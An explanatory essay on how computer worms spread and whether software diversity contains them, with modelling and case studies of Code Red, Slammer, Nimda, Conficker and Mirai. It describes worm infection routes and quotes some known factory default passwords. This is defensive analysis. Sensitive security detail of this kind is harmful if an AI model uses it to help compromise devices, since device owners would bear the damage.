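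Such a virus would still be rare. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated networks of up to 8.5 million machines, in which each new machine linked to three existing ones and was more likely to link to those that already had many links. The infected share settled at about 2e^(−1/(3λ)), which is 7% for a λ of 0.1 and about 0.003% for a λ of 0.03. This would explain the persistent but rare viruses in the data without fine-tuning. But 0.003% of a network with 10,000 machines is less than one machine, so the virus would soon die out there.

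The result also depends on how the machines are linked and on what happens after cleaning. In *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, Eguíluz and Klemm found that a threshold returns if the network is highly clustered and linked machines have correlated numbers of contacts, as they do on the internet. In eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, the biologist Alun Lloyd objects that the model lets a cleaned machine catch the virus again. Repeated infection of the hubs keeps the virus circulating, but this stops if owners patch the hubs while cleaning them.

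Defenders can also take advantage of hubs. In the example above, patching only the 1% of machines that have 300 contacts reduces the relevant ratio from 152 to 1.5. In a simulation of email worms by Zou and colleagues, protecting users with many contacts slowed the outbreak. Serazzi and Zanero, who describe the simulation, treat its results as qualitative, partly because it ignored the tight clusters that companies and interest groups form.

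### A scanning worm has no hubs

When Code Red appeared, the security site incidents.org cited Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's paper to explain how quickly the worm had spread. Roessler (2001), in *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, replied that the paper's scale-free model did not apply. Code Red tried random addresses, so any infected web server could infect any other vulnerable one, regardless of the physical or social links between them. He thought the model was plausible for ordinary viruses and possibly for the Morris worm, which followed existing connections.

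On the network that Code Red used, each host can contact almost all the others, and none is a hub. Serazzi and Zanero cite a finding that parts of the internet cannot reach about 5% of the addresses in use. This near-complete connectivity makes the logistic model the right one and gives a scanning worm a definite threshold. It also means that defenders cannot stop the worm by protecting a small group of machines.

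### How much diversity would have stopped Code Red?

Suppose that only a share m of the hosts Code Red could infect had run Microsoft's flawed web server, and that the rest had run programs without the flaw. The growth rate falls to mK, so

R0 = mK / c

and the outbreak dies out if m is less than c/K. With the measured K of 1.8 an hour, and owners who clean each infected host after 24 hours on average, R0 is 43 when m is 1. To bring it below 1, m must be less than 2.3%. About 98% of the hosts would have had to run something else.

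Even this assumes a quick response. Moore and colleagues note that most hosts took 16 days to fix the flaw that Code Red exploited. If infected hosts had kept scanning for 16 days on average, R0 would have been about 690 and the required share 99.9%.

If owners had disconnected SQL Slammer's victims after one hour on average, R0 would have been about 400, half the figure for a two-hour response. To prevent an epidemic, more than 99.7% of the 75,000 known victims would then have had to run a different database, leaving fewer than 190 vulnerable.

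If all programs have the same market share and each has its own flaws, the number of programs must be greater than R0 to prevent an epidemic. This comes to 44 web server programs for Code Red and about 400 database engines for Slammer, more than anyone could expect a market to produce.

The table below shows how less software diversity would have affected Code Red. It assumes 360,000 hosts in total and an average of 24 hours before owners clean and patch an infected host.

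| Share of hosts with the flawed server | R0 | Doubling time at the start | Hosts infected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43 | 24 minutes | 360,000 |
| 50% | 22 | 48 minutes | 180,000 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 5 hours | 35,500 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 14 hours | 15,000 |
| 2% | 0.9 | no growth | about 7 |

The number of victims falls roughly in proportion to m even while m is well above the epidemic threshold, because hosts without the flaw cannot catch the worm. Diversity mainly protects those hosts until m is small, since herd immunity protects few of the vulnerable ones. When m is 10%, only about 500 of the 36,000 vulnerable hosts escape infection, and at 5%, about 3,000 of 18,000 do.

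Software diversity also gives uninfected hosts more time. A worm takes almost three days to spread from one host to 10,000 when 10% of hosts run the vulnerable software, compared with little more than five hours when all of them do.

### Response times for containment

White and colleagues predicted in 1995 that defenses would have to react to network viruses "more quickly than humans can respond". In 2003, Moore and colleagues examined how fast that reaction would need to be. They expected widespread flaws and uniform software to persist, and considered patching too slow to stop a worm that was already spreading. They therefore studied containment, which means blocking traffic from infected hosts to clean ones.

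One method is to block the addresses of infected hosts. Networks can do this with ordinary filters and without understanding the worm, but they have to identify each new victim separately, and a mistake cuts off a clean host. To stop the outbreak from growing, they have to block hosts, on average, within 1/K of infection, which is 33 minutes for Code Red and nine seconds for Slammer.

The alternative is to block all packets that contain the worm's code. If the worm does not change its code as it spreads, one description of it works against every copy, so the delay counts only once, from the start of the outbreak. In an average outbreak from a single host, Code Red would reach 1% of its vulnerable hosts after about four and a half hours and Slammer after about one minute. To hold infections to 1%, a perfect filter would have to be active everywhere by then.

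Moore and colleagues also allowed for worms that spread faster than average by luck. They concluded that a containment system would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all paths across the internet. They found that most realistic deployments would still let some aggressive worm through.

Diversity makes containment much easier. If only a tenth of the hosts run the flawed program, K is a tenth as large, and the time limit for blocking Code Red's victims one by one rises from 33 minutes to five and a half hours. Human administrators might be able to respond in that time, but the limit for Slammer would still be only 90 seconds.

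### Giving neighbouring machines different software

If an infection can pass only along certain connections, its spread depends on which machines run which program. O'Donnell and Sethu, in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, treated the assignment of software to machines as a version of graph colouring, the problem of giving each point in a network a colour that its neighbours do not have. The colours are different software packages that do the same job. They aimed to stop an attacker on one machine from using a single exploit to take over its neighbours and, through them, the rest of the network.

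O'Donnell and Sethu tested several algorithms for assigning software to machines on a network of contacts taken from their university's email logs. The algorithms are distributed, so the machines work out their software among themselves without a central plan. Because an attacker might interfere with that process, they also studied attacks on the algorithms. Algorithms that combined several strategies withstood attack better than any single strategy. In a second paper, O'Donnell and Sethu (2005) used a map of connections between networks on the internet and a randomly generated network. Even assigning software at random raised the epidemic threshold, and planned assignment raised it further.

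A simple case shows why it helps to plan which machines run which program. Suppose each machine has six contacts and there are two programs. If programs are assigned at random, a machine shares its program with three of its contacts on average, which may be enough for an epidemic. Now suppose every contact is between a desktop and a server. If all the desktops run one program and all the servers run the other, a worm that attacks only one program cannot leave the machine where it starts.

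A scanning worm makes every host a neighbour of every other, so giving all neighbours different programs would take as many programs as there are hosts. The approach also fails if a worm carries exploits for both of the programs that neighbours run, as several later worms did for the systems they attacked.

### Phone viruses and the 9.5% threshold

In *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses*, Wang, González and colleagues (2009) found that existing software diversity may have been enough to prevent an epidemic among smartphones. Researchers had identified more than 420 smartphone viruses since 2004, but none had caused a major outbreak. Wang and colleagues used a phone company's anonymised billing records to simulate two ways a virus could spread.

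Wang and colleagues simulated two ways for a phone virus to spread. In the first, an infected phone sent the virus by multimedia message (MMS) to everyone in its address book two minutes after infection. They approximated the address book by the people the phone's owner had contacted during one month. In the second, the virus could spread by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to phones within ten metres. They used records of nearby phone masts to assign each user a location for every hour. A virus could infect only phones with the operating system it was written for, and they varied m, that system's share of all phones.

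The MMS virus finished spreading within hours, but it could not reach most vulnerable phones if their operating system had a small market share. The virus cannot spread from a phone whose contacts all use other systems. Below a share of 9.5%, phones with the same system formed many small, unconnected groups. Above 9.5%, one large connected group appeared, and a virus that started inside it could reach all of it. In a small part of the network that Wang and colleagues used as an illustration, a system with a 75% share had 80% of its phones in one connected group, while a system with a 25% share had only 6%.

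This threshold does not depend on infected phones being cleaned. Phones in the simulation stayed infected forever. In the logistic model, every vulnerable phone would then catch the virus, but in the simulation, phones running other systems permanently protected many vulnerable ones. In a randomly wired network, a threshold of 9.5% means that a phone reached through one contact has about 10.5 other contacts on average. When 9.5% of phones are vulnerable, about one of those contacts is vulnerable, which is just enough for the virus to keep spreading.

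Smartphones made up less than 5% of all phones at the time, and the most popular smartphone system, Symbian, ran on about 3%. Wang and colleagues concluded that these small shares were the main reason no major outbreak had occurred. They warned that a larger market share could remove this protection.

The 9.5% is an estimate for one company's customers. An address book contains more numbers than its owner calls in a month, which would lower the threshold, as would a tendency among friends to buy the same phone. The simulation infected every vulnerable phone that received a message, but a real virus may need its recipient to open or install something, which would raise the threshold.

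The Bluetooth virus eventually reached every vulnerable phone because people move around, though it spread more slowly when the system's market share was smaller. At a share of 30% it infected 85% of vulnerable phones in a few hours, but at 1% it needed several months to infect them all. The time was proportional to about m^(−0.6), where m is the market share, so halving the share made the outbreak take about 50% longer. Above the MMS threshold, viruses that used both Bluetooth and MMS, such as CommWarrior in 2005, spread about three times as fast as a virus that used only MMS. Below it, they had to rely on Bluetooth and spread more slowly.

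A phone virus can also avoid the threshold by scanning. *New generation of mobile phone viruses and corresponding countermeasures* (2010) describes viruses that try phone numbers outside the user's address book. These extra links connect the islands, so a large outbreak is possible even below the critical market share. If each infected phone sends one message every two minutes to random numbers, all in use, and 3% of phones are vulnerable, the growth rate is 0.9 an hour, half that of Code Red. Random phone numbers are much more likely than random internet addresses to reach a vulnerable machine, which makes up for the slow sending.

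*A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) reports that a virus attacking a popular operating system spreads best by following address books, while one attacking a rare system causes a larger outbreak by scanning. It also notes that no real outbreak had yet occurred, although some systems were gaining large market shares. A market share above the threshold makes an outbreak possible, but someone still has to write a virus that infects phones reliably.

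### Do different systems have different flaws?

All these calculations assume that an exploit for one program does not work on another. Past worms give reason to doubt this. VAX and Sun machines had the same finger overflow in 1988, several versions of Windows had the flaw that Blaster used, and competing security products contained the database engine that Slammer attacked. In each case the products shared code, either because one was derived from the other or both contained the same component.

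Some attacks depend even less on the operating system. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani describe macro viruses, which infect documents instead of programs, as platform-independent. A macro virus can spread between computers with different operating systems if their users open the infected document in the same office program.

Near the threshold, even a small overlap matters. Suppose that a share f of the hosts outside the flawed program's market share m has the same flaw. The share of all hosts that the worm can infect is then

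m + f(1 − m)

For Code Red, a market share of 2% gives an R0 of 0.9, just below the epidemic threshold of 1. If 5% of the other hosts have the same flaw, R0 rises to 3. The outbreak stays below the threshold only if no more than about 0.3% of the other hosts have the flaw.

The overlap matters less when the flawed program has a larger market share. If half of all hosts run it and 5% of the others have the same flaw, the vulnerable share rises from 50% to 52.5%. Diversity still protects most of the people who chose other programs. Defenders who hope for herd immunity need to know much more about shared code than defenders who only want to avoid losing all their machines at once.

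Public databases of known flaws list the affected products, so anyone can count the recorded flaws that two systems share. But the count can miss a component that nobody knows is there, as happened with Slammer, and it covers only flaws that somebody has already found.

### Random memory layouts

Diversity can also come from small differences between copies of one program. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley accepted that uniform systems have many advantages, but argued that computer security had overlooked the benefits of diversity. They discussed several ways to diversify software.

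The most widely used method of this kind is address space layout randomisation, which major operating systems adopted during the 2000s. When a program starts, the operating system places its code, data and libraries at random positions in memory. The program works the same for its users. But many buffer overflow exploits must overwrite an address with one that leads to the attacker's instructions, and that address now differs from machine to machine. Blaster had to guess between two addresses, one for Windows 2000 and one for Windows XP, while a worm attacking machines with random layouts may have to guess among thousands.

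If there are L equally likely positions and a worm makes one guess each time it finds a vulnerable host, the growth rate becomes

K = rN / (2^32 × L)

Sixty-four positions would be enough to bring Code Red's R0 of 43 below 1, and 512 would be enough for Slammer with a response time of one hour. A single software maker can therefore provide in one product the variety that would otherwise require dozens or hundreds of competing products. Administrators still have only one program to learn and one patch to install, which answers much of Spafford's 1988 objection to diversity.

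The protection is weaker than the formula suggests because the flaw is still there on every machine. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, so a worm can cause damage even where it fails to get in. It can also keep guessing at the same host. If there are 65,536 positions and the program restarts with the same layout after each crash, as some servers do, the worm needs about 33,000 tries on average. At one restart a minute, that takes 23 days, and an administrator can hardly overlook so many crashes. If the server accepts 100 tries a second, the worm gets in after five and a half minutes on average. Code Red needed 33 minutes on average to find and infect each new host early in the outbreak, so five and a half more would have slowed it only slightly.

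An attacker can avoid guessing by using a second flaw that reveals where something is in memory. A library that still loads at a fixed address may also be enough. In either case, the same attack works again on every copy of the program.

Random memory layouts do not protect against flaws that don't involve memory addresses, such as sendmail's debug mode and weak passwords, which were two of the Morris worm's three ways in.

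## 2001 to 2010: worms with several routes of entry

A worm with several routes of entry can infect a host that is safe against one of them, as the Morris worm did in 1988. Sadmind/IIS and Nimda in 2001 and Conficker from 2008 also combined several routes.

### How the routes add up

Suppose route j works on a share p_j of all hosts. If the routes are independent, a host that is open to one is no more likely than any other to be open to the next. All of them fail on a given host with a probability equal to the product of the terms 1 − p_j, so the worm can infect a share

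m = 1 − ∏(1 − p_j)

of the hosts. Three routes of 30% each give 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

In practice routes are rarely independent, and the result depends heavily on how much they overlap.

| Three routes of 30% each | Share the worm can infect |
|---|---|
| The same hosts are open to all three | 30% |
| The routes are independent | 66% |
| No host is open to more than one | 90% |

An owner who neglects patches probably neglects passwords too, which moves the result towards 30%. Competing products move it towards 90%, because a web site usually runs only one company's server program, so a worm with an exploit for each program can infect their combined market share. An extra exploit therefore helps the attacker most where owners are split among competing products.

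Extra routes can also raise a worm above the epidemic threshold. Code Red would have stayed just below it, with an R0 of 0.9, if only 2% of its hosts had run the flawed server. Adding an exploit for a second server program with a 2% share would have raised R0 to 1.7, and the worm would have infected about 10,000 of the 14,400 vulnerable hosts unless it died out early by chance. This assumes that the worm could try both exploits at every address without slowing down. If it picked one at random each time, R0 would have stayed at 0.9.

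A route of entry can matter even if it infects few machines directly. Suppose a company has 500 desktops behind a firewall, and 30% of them have a flaw that a worm exploits by scanning. The firewall stops the worm from reaching them from outside. If the worm also emails itself to all 500 employees, and each has a 1% chance of opening the message, email infects only about five desktops, but the chance that it infects at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. That desktop can then scan the others from inside the firewall, and the worm ends up on about 150 machines.

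The same reasoning applies to spread between companies. Suppose each infected machine infects, on average, 0.02 machines at other companies. A worm that relied only on these contacts would die out, and one that only scanned internally would never leave the first company. If it does both, the 150 infected machines start outbreaks at three other companies on average. *Optimizing Hybrid Spreading in Metapopulations* analyzes populations made up of separate groups and confirms that combining local and long-distance spread can succeed even when neither would be enough by itself.

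### Sadmind/IIS: Solaris machines that attacked Windows servers

In May 2001, two months before Code Red, a worm attacked two unrelated operating systems. It entered machines running Solaris, Sun's version of Unix, through a two-year-old buffer overflow in the administration program sadmind (CERT/CC, 2001). From there it attacked other Solaris machines and, through a seven-month-old flaw, Microsoft's IIS web servers, where it replaced web pages with an insult to the US government.

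CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-2001-02* (2001) reports more than 500 compromised Solaris machines and more than 6,000 defaced IIS servers. Only the Solaris machines seem to have spread the worm, since it describes altered pages on the IIS servers but no attacks from them. The worm's growth rate therefore depended on the number of vulnerable Solaris machines, although more than nine in ten known victims ran Windows.

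Patching every IIS server would have prevented the defacements without slowing the worm's spread. Patching the Solaris machines would have stopped both, but their owners were different people, who had less reason to notice the problem because the worm altered a Solaris machine's own home page only after that machine had broken into 2,000 IIS servers. With about 6,000 known victims, no more than about three machines can have reached that number.

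Sadmind/IIS also made later attacks easier by leaving a back door. A server log in the advisory shows it copying Windows' command interpreter to a file called root.exe and then running commands by requesting that file over the web. In September, Nimda searched for such back doors.

### Nimda: from desktops to servers and back

Nimda appeared on 18 September 2001 and infected Windows desktops and servers. In its advisory on the worm, CERT/CC (2001) describes five routes.

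Nimda collected email addresses from each infected machine and mailed itself to them, repeating this every ten days. It labelled the attached program as a sound file. Older versions of Internet Explorer ran the attachment automatically, so a user could infect a machine just by previewing the message. The flaw affected any mail program that used Internet Explorer to display messages, so customers could choose a different product and still have the flawed component, as with the database engine that Slammer attacked. Users could also infect a patched machine by opening the attachment.

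Desktops infected with Nimda scanned for IIS servers and broke in through several known flaws, including the one that sadmind/IIS had used, or through back doors that sadmind/IIS and Code Red II had left. On each server, Nimda added a script to the web pages so that visitors' browsers would download the worm, and some browsers ran it automatically. It also saved copies of itself in every shared folder it could write to. Another user could start a copy by selecting it in Windows Explorer with the preview turned on.

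Nimda scanned for servers from infected desktops and used the servers' web pages to infect more desktops, so running different programs on desktops and servers did not contain it.

At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Staniford and colleagues saw Nimda's connection attempts rise from almost none to nearly 100 a second within half an hour. They explain that email helped the worm get past firewalls, because many firewalls let mail through and relied on the mail server to remove anything harmful. The server could recognize only worms that somebody had already analyzed, so for the first minutes or hours Nimda could pass through and then spread across the internal network by its other routes.

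The laboratory recorded 63,000 hosts with Nimda over several months. This is probably an undercount because it includes only hosts that attacked web servers. Of the three worms Code Red, Code Red II and Nimda, about 20,000 hosts attacked the laboratory with two, and 1,000 used all three. Many owners evidently left their machines open to repeated infection, though the same address may sometimes have belonged to different machines.

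### Conficker adds passwords and USB sticks

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft patched a flaw in the Windows service that shares files and printers. Chinese hackers had reportedly been selling an exploit for $37.80 (Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*). The first version of Conficker began to spread on 21 November, using only this flaw.

*Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) recorded Conficker's first day from a large block of unused addresses. The number of addresses scanning the block rose from about 2,000 an hour to 115,000. Conficker's faulty random number generator always left two of the 32 bits of an address unchanged, so random scanning could reach only a quarter of the internet.

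This fault gives a rough measure of how the worm was spreading. Before the outbreak, about 25% of the scanning machines had addresses in the reachable quarter. Among machines that began scanning between 1:30 and 5:00 UTC, the share rose to more than 70%. If infections by other means were spread evenly across all addresses, random scanning caused at least 60% of the new infections.

Conficker also scanned its own local network and the neighbourhoods of machines it had already infected. Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2015), in *Hybrid Epidemics*, fitted a model to the first day's data and concluded that none of the three ways of scanning would have caused an epidemic alone. This is compatible with Aben's data, because random scanning could have caused most infections even if its R0 alone was below 1. All three ways of scanning exploited the same flaw, so the result is evidence that combining local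 and distant targets helps a worm spread, not that combining exploits does.

A second version, Conficker B, followed on 29 December. It tried more than 240 common passwords on other machines' shared folders. It also copied itself to USB sticks, where it used Autorun, the Windows feature that offers to start a program when somebody inserts a disk or stick. Conficker labelled its option "Open folder to view files", so people who only wanted to see the contents ran the worm.

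By early February 2009, Porras and colleagues had counted just under 1 million active addresses for the first version of Conficker and just under 3 million for Conficker B, although the first version had a head start of more than five weeks. They suspected that Conficker B had spread further largely because it could also spread by guessing passwords and through USB sticks. Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012) agree in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 12*, and say the first version did poorly mainly because so many computer owners had installed the patch for the flaw it exploited.

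The comparison is confounded because Conficker B also shut down antivirus programs, which would have helped it survive. The original route was also still open on many machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) cites a figure that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009.

### How many machines, and for how long

Machines infected with Conficker checked a new list of 250 domain names for instructions every day. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, took control of the names and logged every machine that contacted them, an arrangement called a sinkhole.

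On 25 January 2009 the sinkhole logged 1.51 million addresses, and 1.27 million scanned the network that Aben was monitoring. Only 581,000 appeared in both records. Biologists estimate animal populations from two samples by multiplying the sample sizes and dividing by the overlap. The same method gives about 3.3 million infected addresses. This estimate is rough, because some addresses may not have had Conficker and firewalls may have hidden the same machines from both records, but it is close to the count by Porras and colleagues from early February. The Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies and researchers, estimated a peak of 7 million computers.

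As with Code Red, changing addresses inflated counts taken over longer periods. The sinkhole logged 223 million addresses during 2009, and in Germany a machine's address typically changed every 24 hours. Asghari and colleagues therefore used average hourly counts, which miss machines that are switched off but allow a fair comparison of trends.

In most countries, the number of machines infected with Conficker peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. It then fell by 37% a year in the median country, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although the attackers had abandoned them long before. Owners seem to have removed Conficker more slowly than people replaced Windows XP machines. Countries with national programmes to notify owners and help them clean up did no better than others. In March 2016, Conficker still accounted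 for 20% of the attacks that the security company Check Point recognised, according to eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems*.

### Routes that different software does not block

Conficker survived partly through password attacks. Batchelder and colleagues examined three weeks of data from Microsoft's security software and distinguished the worm's routes of entry by the traces each left. A password attack, for example, created a scheduled task that tried to reinfect the machine at regular intervals. Kandek (2012) summarizes the results in *Microsoft SIR 2012*, attributing between 54% and 89% of infections to passwords and stolen logins. On Windows XP, 43% of infections still came through the flaw that the worm had originally exploited.

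Silicon Republic's *92pc of Conficker infections down to stolen passwords* (2012) reports that 92% of infections came through passwords and 8% through the flaw. A Microsoft press release (2012) specifies that the 92% refers to organisations, which patch more reliably than home users. These figures do not show how Conficker first spread. By late 2011 many owners had closed the original route by patching, which would have raised the share of infections through passwords even if weak passwords had become no more common.

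The passwords that worked included "admin", "12345" and "security", according to a Microsoft blog post (2012). Conficker also used the access rights of whoever was logged in. If an administrator logged in to an infected machine, the worm could enter every other machine that the administrator could, however strong the password. Kandek is therefore too optimistic in arguing that owners could have blocked every attempt with patches, simple password rules and changes to Autorun. NotPetya also used stolen logins in 2017.

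| Route | Used by | What would have blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a server program or Windows service | all three worms | a patch, or a program without the flaw |
| Flaw in Internet Explorer | Nimda | a patch, or mail and web programs that did not use it |
| Files that users opened | Nimda, Conficker | more careful users, safer default settings |
| Open shared folders | Nimda | stricter permissions |
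| Weak passwords and logged-in accounts | Conficker | stronger passwords, fewer shared rights |
| Back doors from earlier worms | Nimda | proper cleaning after the earlier infection |

Using a different product blocks a worm's route through a flaw in one product, unless both share the flawed code. It does little against weak passwords, shared folders or users who open infected files. A company could buy software from five makers and still have a password monoculture if it used the same administrator password on every machine.

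### What diversity still achieved

Getting into a machine is not enough if the worm's program cannot run there. Nimda and Conficker ran only on Windows, and sadmind/IIS apparently spread only from Solaris. If a share w of hosts runs the worm's operating system and each route works on a share p_j of those hosts, the worm can infect a share

w × [1 − ∏(1 − p_j)]

of all hosts. No number of extra routes can raise this above w. If half of all hosts run Windows and the worm has three independent routes of 30%, it can infect 33% of the total. To exceed w, the attacker has to supply a version for another system, as Morris did for the VAX and the Sun-3. A password that works on both systems makes this easier, because the attacker doesn't need a second flaw.

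Conficker could infect Windows XP and Vista but not Windows 7, which included the patch from the start. Across 62 countries, Asghari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between XP and Vista's combined market share and peak infections per broadband subscriber. But that share varied only from roughly 70% to nearly 100%, while the peaks varied about a hundredfold. Countries with less developed computing and internet use also had more infections per vulnerable user, so much of the correlation may reflect poor maintenance rather than uniform software.

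Each added route also takes the attacker more work and usually reaches fewer new hosts than the one before. If each route works on 30% of hosts, independently of the others, the second adds 21 percentage points, the third 15 and the fourth 10. The extra work was modest for these worms because none needed a newly discovered flaw. Sadmind/IIS used two old flaws, Nimda reused one of them along with back doors left by other worms, and Conficker's second route needed little more than a list of passwords. Diversity makes more work for an attacker who must find a new flaw in every product, though a worm that could devise a new route for each host would avoid much of that work.

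## 2016: Mirai and the passwords built into cheap devices

In 2016, Mirai infected several hundred thousand security cameras, video recorders and home routers by logging in with user names and passwords that manufacturers had set at the factory. At first it exploited no software bugs. Its operators used the devices as a botnet for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that nobody else can reach it. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, two of the three men behind Mirai had founded a company that sold Minecraft servers protection against such attacks and also launched attacks that it then offered to stop. They brought in the third to help build and run the botnet.

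### Scanning, guessing and loading

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes the infection cycle using Mirai's source code, which one of its creators published on 30 September 2016. An infected device sent connection requests to random addresses, looking for Telnet, an old service for typing commands on a remote machine. If a machine answered, Mirai tried to log in with ten username and password pairs picked at random from a list of 62. When a pair worked, the infected device sent the victim's address and login to a report server.

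A separate program, the loader, then logged in to the device, identified its system type, and installed a version of Mirai compiled for its processor. The new copy shut down Telnet and any rival malware, then scanned for more devices to infect while it waited for attack commands.

Mirai fits the definition of a worm only loosely, because infected devices found the victims but the attackers' server, called the loader, infected them. Growth still depends on the number of infected devices, as in the logistic model, until the loader reaches its capacity. After that, the loader can add only a fixed number of devices a minute. Without the loader and the report server, which receives the addresses of victims, infected devices can still find victims but cannot infect them. Defenders could therefore try to stop the spread by shutting down these servers, which Code Red did not have.

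N includes only devices with Telnet open to the internet and a login on Mirai's list. *IoT Security* (2018) distinguishes them from devices with Telnet closed, which Mirai could not connect to, and from those with other passwords, which it could only attack in vain. Even a vulnerable device survived most visits, because Mirai tried only ten of the 62 pairs each time. If each device accepts one pair, the growth rate is

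K = (10/62) × rN / A

where A is the number of addresses Mirai scanned. This was about 3.95 billion, since the program skipped 340 million.

### How many devices Mirai infected

Mirai's scans were recognizable because the code put the target's own address in a field of each opening packet that normally contains a random 32-bit number. Antonakakis and colleagues monitored 4.7 million addresses for seven months and recorded 116 billion such packets, where chance would have produced about 86 packets. The packets came from 55 million addresses, but this overstated the number of infected devices because their addresses changed, so the researchers counted only the hosts that were scanning at the start of each hour.

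By this measure, Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016. The number briefly reached 600,000 in late November, after one group of attackers added an exploit for home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. In *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, Bursztein attributes more than 600,000 infections to the password list, although he co-wrote the paper. The timing suggests that passwords alone account for about half the peak.

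Other estimates were lower. Softpedia's *Mirai botnet comprised of over 120,000 IoT devices per day* (2016) reports a count from more than 500 decoy devices, which could record only the bots that contacted them.

### The doubling time of 75 minutes

Antonakakis and colleagues say that Mirai initially doubled every 75 or 76 minutes, which would make K about 0.55 an hour. They don't show how they calculated the doubling time, but it is probably an average over the first 20 hours rather than a measured growth rate. Starting from one infected device, if the number doubled every 75 minutes, it would reach about 65,500 after 20 hours, and they report 64,500 infections at that point.

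Mirai's early growth was not exponential. On 1 August, 834 devices began scanning within the first minute, and 11,000 were infected within ten minutes. The number of infected devices then took almost 20 hours to grow sixfold, an average doubling time of nearly eight hours.

Scanning by infected devices cannot account for most of the first 11,000 infections. The 116 billion recorded packets imply that an average bot tried roughly 20 addresses a second. At that rate, with 300,000 vulnerable devices, the formula gives a K of about 0.9 an hour, but growth from 834 to 11,000 infections in nine minutes requires a K of 17. Earlier that morning, somebody had scanned the internet for about two hours from a single address at a US hosting company. The attackers probably used this scan to collect a list of devices and had the loader infect them all, much as Witty's author started with a prepared list.

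Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that Mirai grew slowly because the devices were weak, because guessing passwords often failed, or because the loader could not keep up. The formula already accounts for the first two reasons, yet it still predicts faster growth than Mirai's average after the first ten minutes. The loader is therefore a more likely explanation, as is the shorter password list in early versions, which would have reduced N.

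### Why rebooting did not help

Mirai deleted its own file after starting, so a reboot removed it, as it did Code Red. But the device then started Telnet again with the same password, so it could be reinfected.

Over the seven months, each monitored address received about 24,700 of Mirai's packets, or one every 12 minutes. If one visit in six includes the right password, a vulnerable device stays clean for about 75 minutes on average after a reboot, which matches the published doubling time only by coincidence. The estimate is rough because scanning varied over the period and some packets came from variants that attacked other services. But even with daily reboots, vulnerable devices would have been infected about 95% of the time.

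Rebooting a device removed Mirai but left the device open to reinfection. To keep it clean, the owner also had to change the password or block Telnet. For one large group of devices, changing the password was practically impossible.

### Many brands, one password

One of the pairs on Mirai's list was "root" and "xc3511". Flashpoint's *Mirai Botnet* traces this pair to XiongMai Technologies in Hangzhou, which made circuit boards and software for cameras and video recorders. XiongMai sold them to other companies, which put them into products under their own names, a practice called white-label manufacture. Security Affairs reports that by 2018 the consultancy SEC Consult had identified more than 100 companies selling XiongMai's equipment under their own brands.

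Two brands of recorder could therefore have the same board, firmware and password, and differ only in their cases. As with the database engine that Slammer attacked, the market looked diverse because the same components were sold inside differently branded products.

Owners could change the password for the recorder's web page, but this did not change the Telnet password. XiongMai had written the Telnet password into the firmware without the tools needed to change it, and the web page did not show that the Telnet account existed. The device also started Telnet automatically, from a file that was hard to edit. An owner who set a strong web password could believe the device was safe while Mirai logged in through Telnet.

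Pen Test Partners, a security testing company, examined the kit that brands used to customise XiongMai's software. The kit left Telnet on with the fixed password by default, and the company thinks XiongMai told its customers too little about how to customise the software. The brands therefore share some of the responsibility, though a brand that did not know about the login had little reason to look for it.

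Flashpoint found about 515,000 devices on the internet with the web server version it associated with the problem. This is an upper estimate of XiongMai's contribution to N, because a device's web page could be reachable from the internet while a router blocked Telnet. Mirai's population across all makers was at most 300,000 before it gained the router exploit.

It is unclear how many of those 300,000 were XiongMai's. Antonakakis and colleagues name Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik as the makers of most of the infected devices they could identify, but they could identify only 31.5% of the responses they collected from infected addresses. Flashpoint argues that researchers recognised Dahua's devices early because of their distinctive interface, and that a very large share of the attacking addresses belonged to XiongMai products. Both accounts can be true because an unbranded board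 is much harder to recognise from outside.

Other suppliers had the same problem. In February 2016, half a year before Mirai, CERT/CC warned in *Zhuhai Raysharp firmware for DVRs from multiple vendors contains hard-coded credentials* (2016) that recorders from several brands shared one administrator password. DShield had persuaded one manufacturer to turn off Telnet about two years before the attacks, but not all manufacturers did so.

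XiongMai announced a recall of millions of devices in October 2016, according to Krebs on Security (2016). Two years later, Krebs on Security (2018) reported that the administrator account on its devices came with a blank password, and that a hidden account called "default" had the password "tluafed". The advisory *Hangzhou Xiongmai Technology Co., Ltd XMeye P2P Cloud Server*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, stated that the company had provided no fix.

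Shared firmware explains only part of Mirai's reach, because its password list also covered products from dozens of makers with different software and processors. Unlike Morris, Mirai's operators compiled their program for many processors, and a login works on any device that accepts it, whether or not its software has flaws. Varied software gave these devices little protection because the attacker needed only a longer list of passwords.

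### The attacks on Krebs, OVH and Dyn

Mirai's first well-known targets were the French hosting company OVH, from 18 September 2016, and the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs, where traffic peaked at 623 gigabits a second on 21 September. Akamai then stopped protecting the blog. Antonakakis and colleagues found that 96% of 12,847 attacking addresses matched addresses Mirai was scanning from at the time. OVH reported more than a terabit a second from 145,000 devices, but it did not take part in their study, so they could not check these figures.

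On 21 October, attackers flooded Dyn, a company that translated website names into internet addresses for its customers. Users could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and many other sites, although the attackers had not flooded those sites themselves. Antonakakis and colleagues found that all the Dyn addresses under attack belonged to name servers for Sony's PlayStation, and concluded that the attackers were probably targeting game services. About 71% of the 107,000 attacking addresses matched those of Mirai's scanners, so other machines may have taken part.

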